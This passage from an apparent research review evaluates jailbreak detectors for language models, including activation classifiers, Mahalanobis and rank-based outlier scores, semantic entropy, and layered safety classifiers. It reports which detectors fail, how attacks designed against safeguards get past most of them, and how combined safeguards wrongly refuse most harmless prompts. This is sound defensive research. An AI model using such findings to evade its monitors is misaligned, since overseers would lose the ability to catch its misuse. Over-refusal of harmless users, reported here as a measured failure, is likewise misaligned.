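The AUC of 0.090 means that the score separated the two groups of prompts well, but in the wrong direction. Nikolenko and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the groups, but complete overlap would give an AUC of about 0.5. The score probably responds to some feature of wording or format that is common in AdvBench and even more common in the harmless JailbreakBench prompts. Some of the JailbreakBench prompts labeled harmless are also not harmless, such as one that asks for an email prompting a user for their login credentials.

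The study also provides little evidence about jailbreaks. Its harmful datasets are collections of harmful requests, and the researchers didn't check whether the models would have answered them. They also didn't compare the scores with simple features such as the prompt's length, topic or perplexity. With the WildJailbreak prompts as the harmless set, monotonicity on Qwen had an AUC of 1.000 against both AdvBench and HarmBench. A difference in format between the datasets could explain this perfect separation as easily as a difference in intent.

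### Classifiers that read internal activations

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, trained a classifier on a model's activations instead of choosing a score in advance. For each layer, they arranged the activations in a three-dimensional table of prompts, token positions and features. They then approximated the value for prompt n, position t and feature j as

X(n, t, j) ≈ Σᵣ aᵣ(n) bᵣ(t) cᵣ(j)

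where r runs from 1 to 20. Each of the 20 terms is a pattern across positions and features, and aᵣ(n) is the strength of that pattern in prompt n. Every prompt is thus reduced to 20 numbers per layer. A small classifier learned from these numbers to distinguish jailbreaks from harmless prompts.

The researchers tested eight models, including ordinary and instruction-tuned versions of GPT-J, Llama and Mistral, and Mamba2, which has a different architecture. They report high F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on every model. The two kinds of prompt were already separable in early layers.

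They then used the classifier to intervene in a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed. When the estimated probability of a jailbreak at a layer exceeded 0.7, the model skipped that layer. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted the answers to 6 of 100 harmless prompts. Skipping only the attention components, which combine information from different tokens, stopped 61 jailbreaks and disrupted the answers to 8 harmless prompts.

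These figures measure the intervention, not the detector's accuracy. Incoherent answers to jailbreaks counted as successes, and the results don't include how many of the 100 jailbreaks would have worked without the intervention. The test and training jailbreaks came from the same collection. Most of the test jailbreaks used role-play or told the model to ignore its rules, and none were GCG strings, so the results don't show how well the classifier detects other kinds of attack.

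The classifier may also have learned to recognise the form of a jailbreak rather than its purpose. Hoffend (2025) raised this possibility in a forum post about Llama-3.1-70B. Jailbreaks often contain role-play instructions, fake system tags and other added text, and a model could process prompts with such text differently even if they requested nothing harmful. A good test would add the same kinds of text to harmless questions.

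### Outlier scores on activations

An outlier score compares a prompt's activations with those of ordinary prompts, so it doesn't need examples of jailbreaks. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the change in activations from one layer to the next with a simplified Mahalanobis distance, which standardises each feature separately and doesn't account for how the features vary together.

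The detector combines the scores from all layers because the most informative layer depends on the model. For backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training, this layer was in the middle of Llama 3 but near the end of Gemma 2. *TrajGuard* (2026) also uses a Mahalanobis distance but recomputes it for each token of the answer, so it can detect a jailbreak that becomes apparent only after the model starts to comply.

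Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, replace distances with ranks. Their detector, MTK, stores the activations of 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. For a new prompt, it works in three steps:

1. At each layer, it ranks all 1,600 reference prompts by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt.
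2. It averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts. If the ten nearest references are all harmless, the average is 5.5. If they are all harmful and the next ten are harmless, it is 15.5.
3. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, compares the resulting series of averages with those of harmless prompts.

The idea is that a jailbreak resembles harmful requests at some of the model's layers and harmless requests at others, while an ordinary prompt resembles harmless requests at all of them.

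The researchers compared MTK with seven other detectors on four models and ten kinds of jailbreak. MTK had the highest AUC in 31 of the 40 combinations, and its average for each model was between 0.923 and 0.953. Several other detectors changed direction from one model to another. These are the AUCs for one attack, called SAA:

| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
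| GradSafe, which uses gradients | 0.886 | 0.065 | 0.043 | 0.012 |
| HSF, a classifier of the last layer's activations | 0.825 | 0.002 | 0.948 | 0.976 |
| SelfDefend, a second language model that judges the prompt | 0.946 | 0.946 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| MTK | 0.961 | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.835 |

As with entropy on images, an operator can't assume that the direction found on one model will hold on another. SelfDefend was stable across models, probably because it uses the text of the prompt rather than the target model's activations.

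### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

Zhang and colleagues also measured false alarms on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. They set each detector to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts and then tested it on GCG jailbreaks and on alarming but harmless prompts from a benchmark called OR-Bench. They repeated the test after adding OR-Bench prompts to each detector's harmless training examples:

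| Detector | Jailbreaks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Jailbreaks flagged, with added examples | Harmless prompts flagged, with added examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCuff (gradients) | 90% | 12% | 85% | 8% |
| GradSafe (gradients) | 71% | 9% | 67% | 8% |
| HSF (activation classifier) | 38% | 32% | 23% | 27% |
| HiddenDetect (similarity to activations for refusals) | 83% | 6% | 80% | 4% |
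| SaP (learned safe region of activations) | 73% | 3% | 41% | 1% |
| SelfDefend (second language model) | 99% | 55% | 99% | 26% |
| SmoothLLM (changes in the answer when the prompt is altered) | 95% | 4% | 81% | 2% |
| MTK (neighbour ranks) | – | – | 95% | 2% |

The detector that flagged the most jailbreaks also flagged more than half of the harmless prompts. A false positive rate measured on ordinary prompts can therefore be far below the rate for users such as shop owners asking about shoplifting or nurses asking about overdoses.

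MTK's results belong in the last two columns because 200 of its 800 harmless reference prompts came from OR-Bench. It still had the best combination of the two rates among detectors with added examples, but its 2% rate may not hold for alarming prompts from other sources.

The paper's two sets of results are also hard to reconcile. In one, SmoothLLM flagged 95% of GCG attacks with a false positive rate of 6% on ordinary prompts, which implies an AUC of at least 0.89 on those prompts. In the comparison of ten attacks, its AUC for GCG on Llama 2 was only 0.551. That comparison used some different harmless prompts, which may explain part of the gap.

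MTK's performance also depends on its reference prompts. With 200 of each kind instead of 800, its average AUC over three attacks on Llama 2 fell from 0.938 to 0.838. With reference prompts from other datasets, the average AUC was 0.880.

### Disagreement among answers

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a detector can measure disagreement with a single model. To measure semantic entropy, the detector samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups' shares. With ten answers, the semantic entropy is zero if all are refusals and 0.693 if five are refusals and the other five all give the same instructions.

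Semantic entropy is also zero if all ten answers comply in the same way, so a jailbreak that works every time produces no disagreement. This resembles an attack that makes every member of an image ensemble confident in the same wrong class. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes four attempts to have AI systems do research on their own, one of which tested semantic entropy as a jailbreak detector. The method didn't detect jailbreaks effectively, and the AI system then investigated whether consistent answers explained the misses.

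In *NegBLEURT Forest*, Sleem, Francois and colleagues (2025) compare answers with the refusals expected from a safe model instead of only with one another. Their score accounts for negation, and an outlier detector then identifies anomalous answers. Because the refusals are a fixed reference, the detector can in principle catch a jailbreak that produces the same harmful answer every time.

### Disagreement among safety classifiers

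Developers also use separate models to judge whether a prompt or an answer is harmful. These safety classifiers often disagree. *PandaGuard* (2025) found only moderate agreement among GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3, even when all three received the same instructions. In an older comparison on 200 jailbreak prompts and responses, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) found that Llama Guard matched the majority of human labellers 72.0% of the time, compared with 78.3% for HarmBench's classifier and 87.7% for Llama Guard 2.

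A classifier's confidence may not indicate when it is wrong. For each of 12 models, *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) measured a classifier's average confidence on the model's answers and its agreement with a second check of the same answers. The correlation between the two was only 0.31, which is not statistically significant with so few models. Agreement was lowest for the models that were easiest to jailbreak.

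None of these studies tested whether prompts that classifiers disagree on are more likely to be attacks. The classifiers could just as well disagree because they define harm differently. Their disagreement would then resemble aleatoric uncertainty, since adding more classifiers would not resolve it.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied whether different safeguards fail on the same harmful requests. They protected Vicuna-7B with seven safeguards, including a filter similar to perplexity, a safety classifier and two classifiers of the model's activations. They attacked each safeguard separately with 100 harmful requests and recorded which requests succeeded.

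Some requests are easier to get answered than others, so failures will be correlated even if the safeguards have nothing in common. To estimate this effect, the researchers ran the same attack twice on the unprotected model. The correlation between the two runs was 0.62. Only 5 of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a higher correlation, and by at most 0.026, too little to distinguish from chance. The safeguards did not fail independently, but the experiment can't show that similarities between them were the reason.

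The attacks were designed with the safeguards in mind, so this test was harder than the earlier ones. Without protection, 74% of the attacks succeeded. The safety classifier reduced this to 3%, and a method that compares the model's answers across slightly altered copies of the prompt reduced it to 65%. The other five safeguards made no measurable difference. One of the activation classifiers had separated ordinary harmful and harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.93, but it blocked none of the attacks. A second kind of attack succeeded against the safety classifier 19% of the time.

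Combining the safeguards also caused many false alarms. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each safeguard with an adjustable threshold to block 1% of a separate set of ordinary instructions. The full combination wrongly refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% they had predicted from the individual safeguards' results on those prompts.
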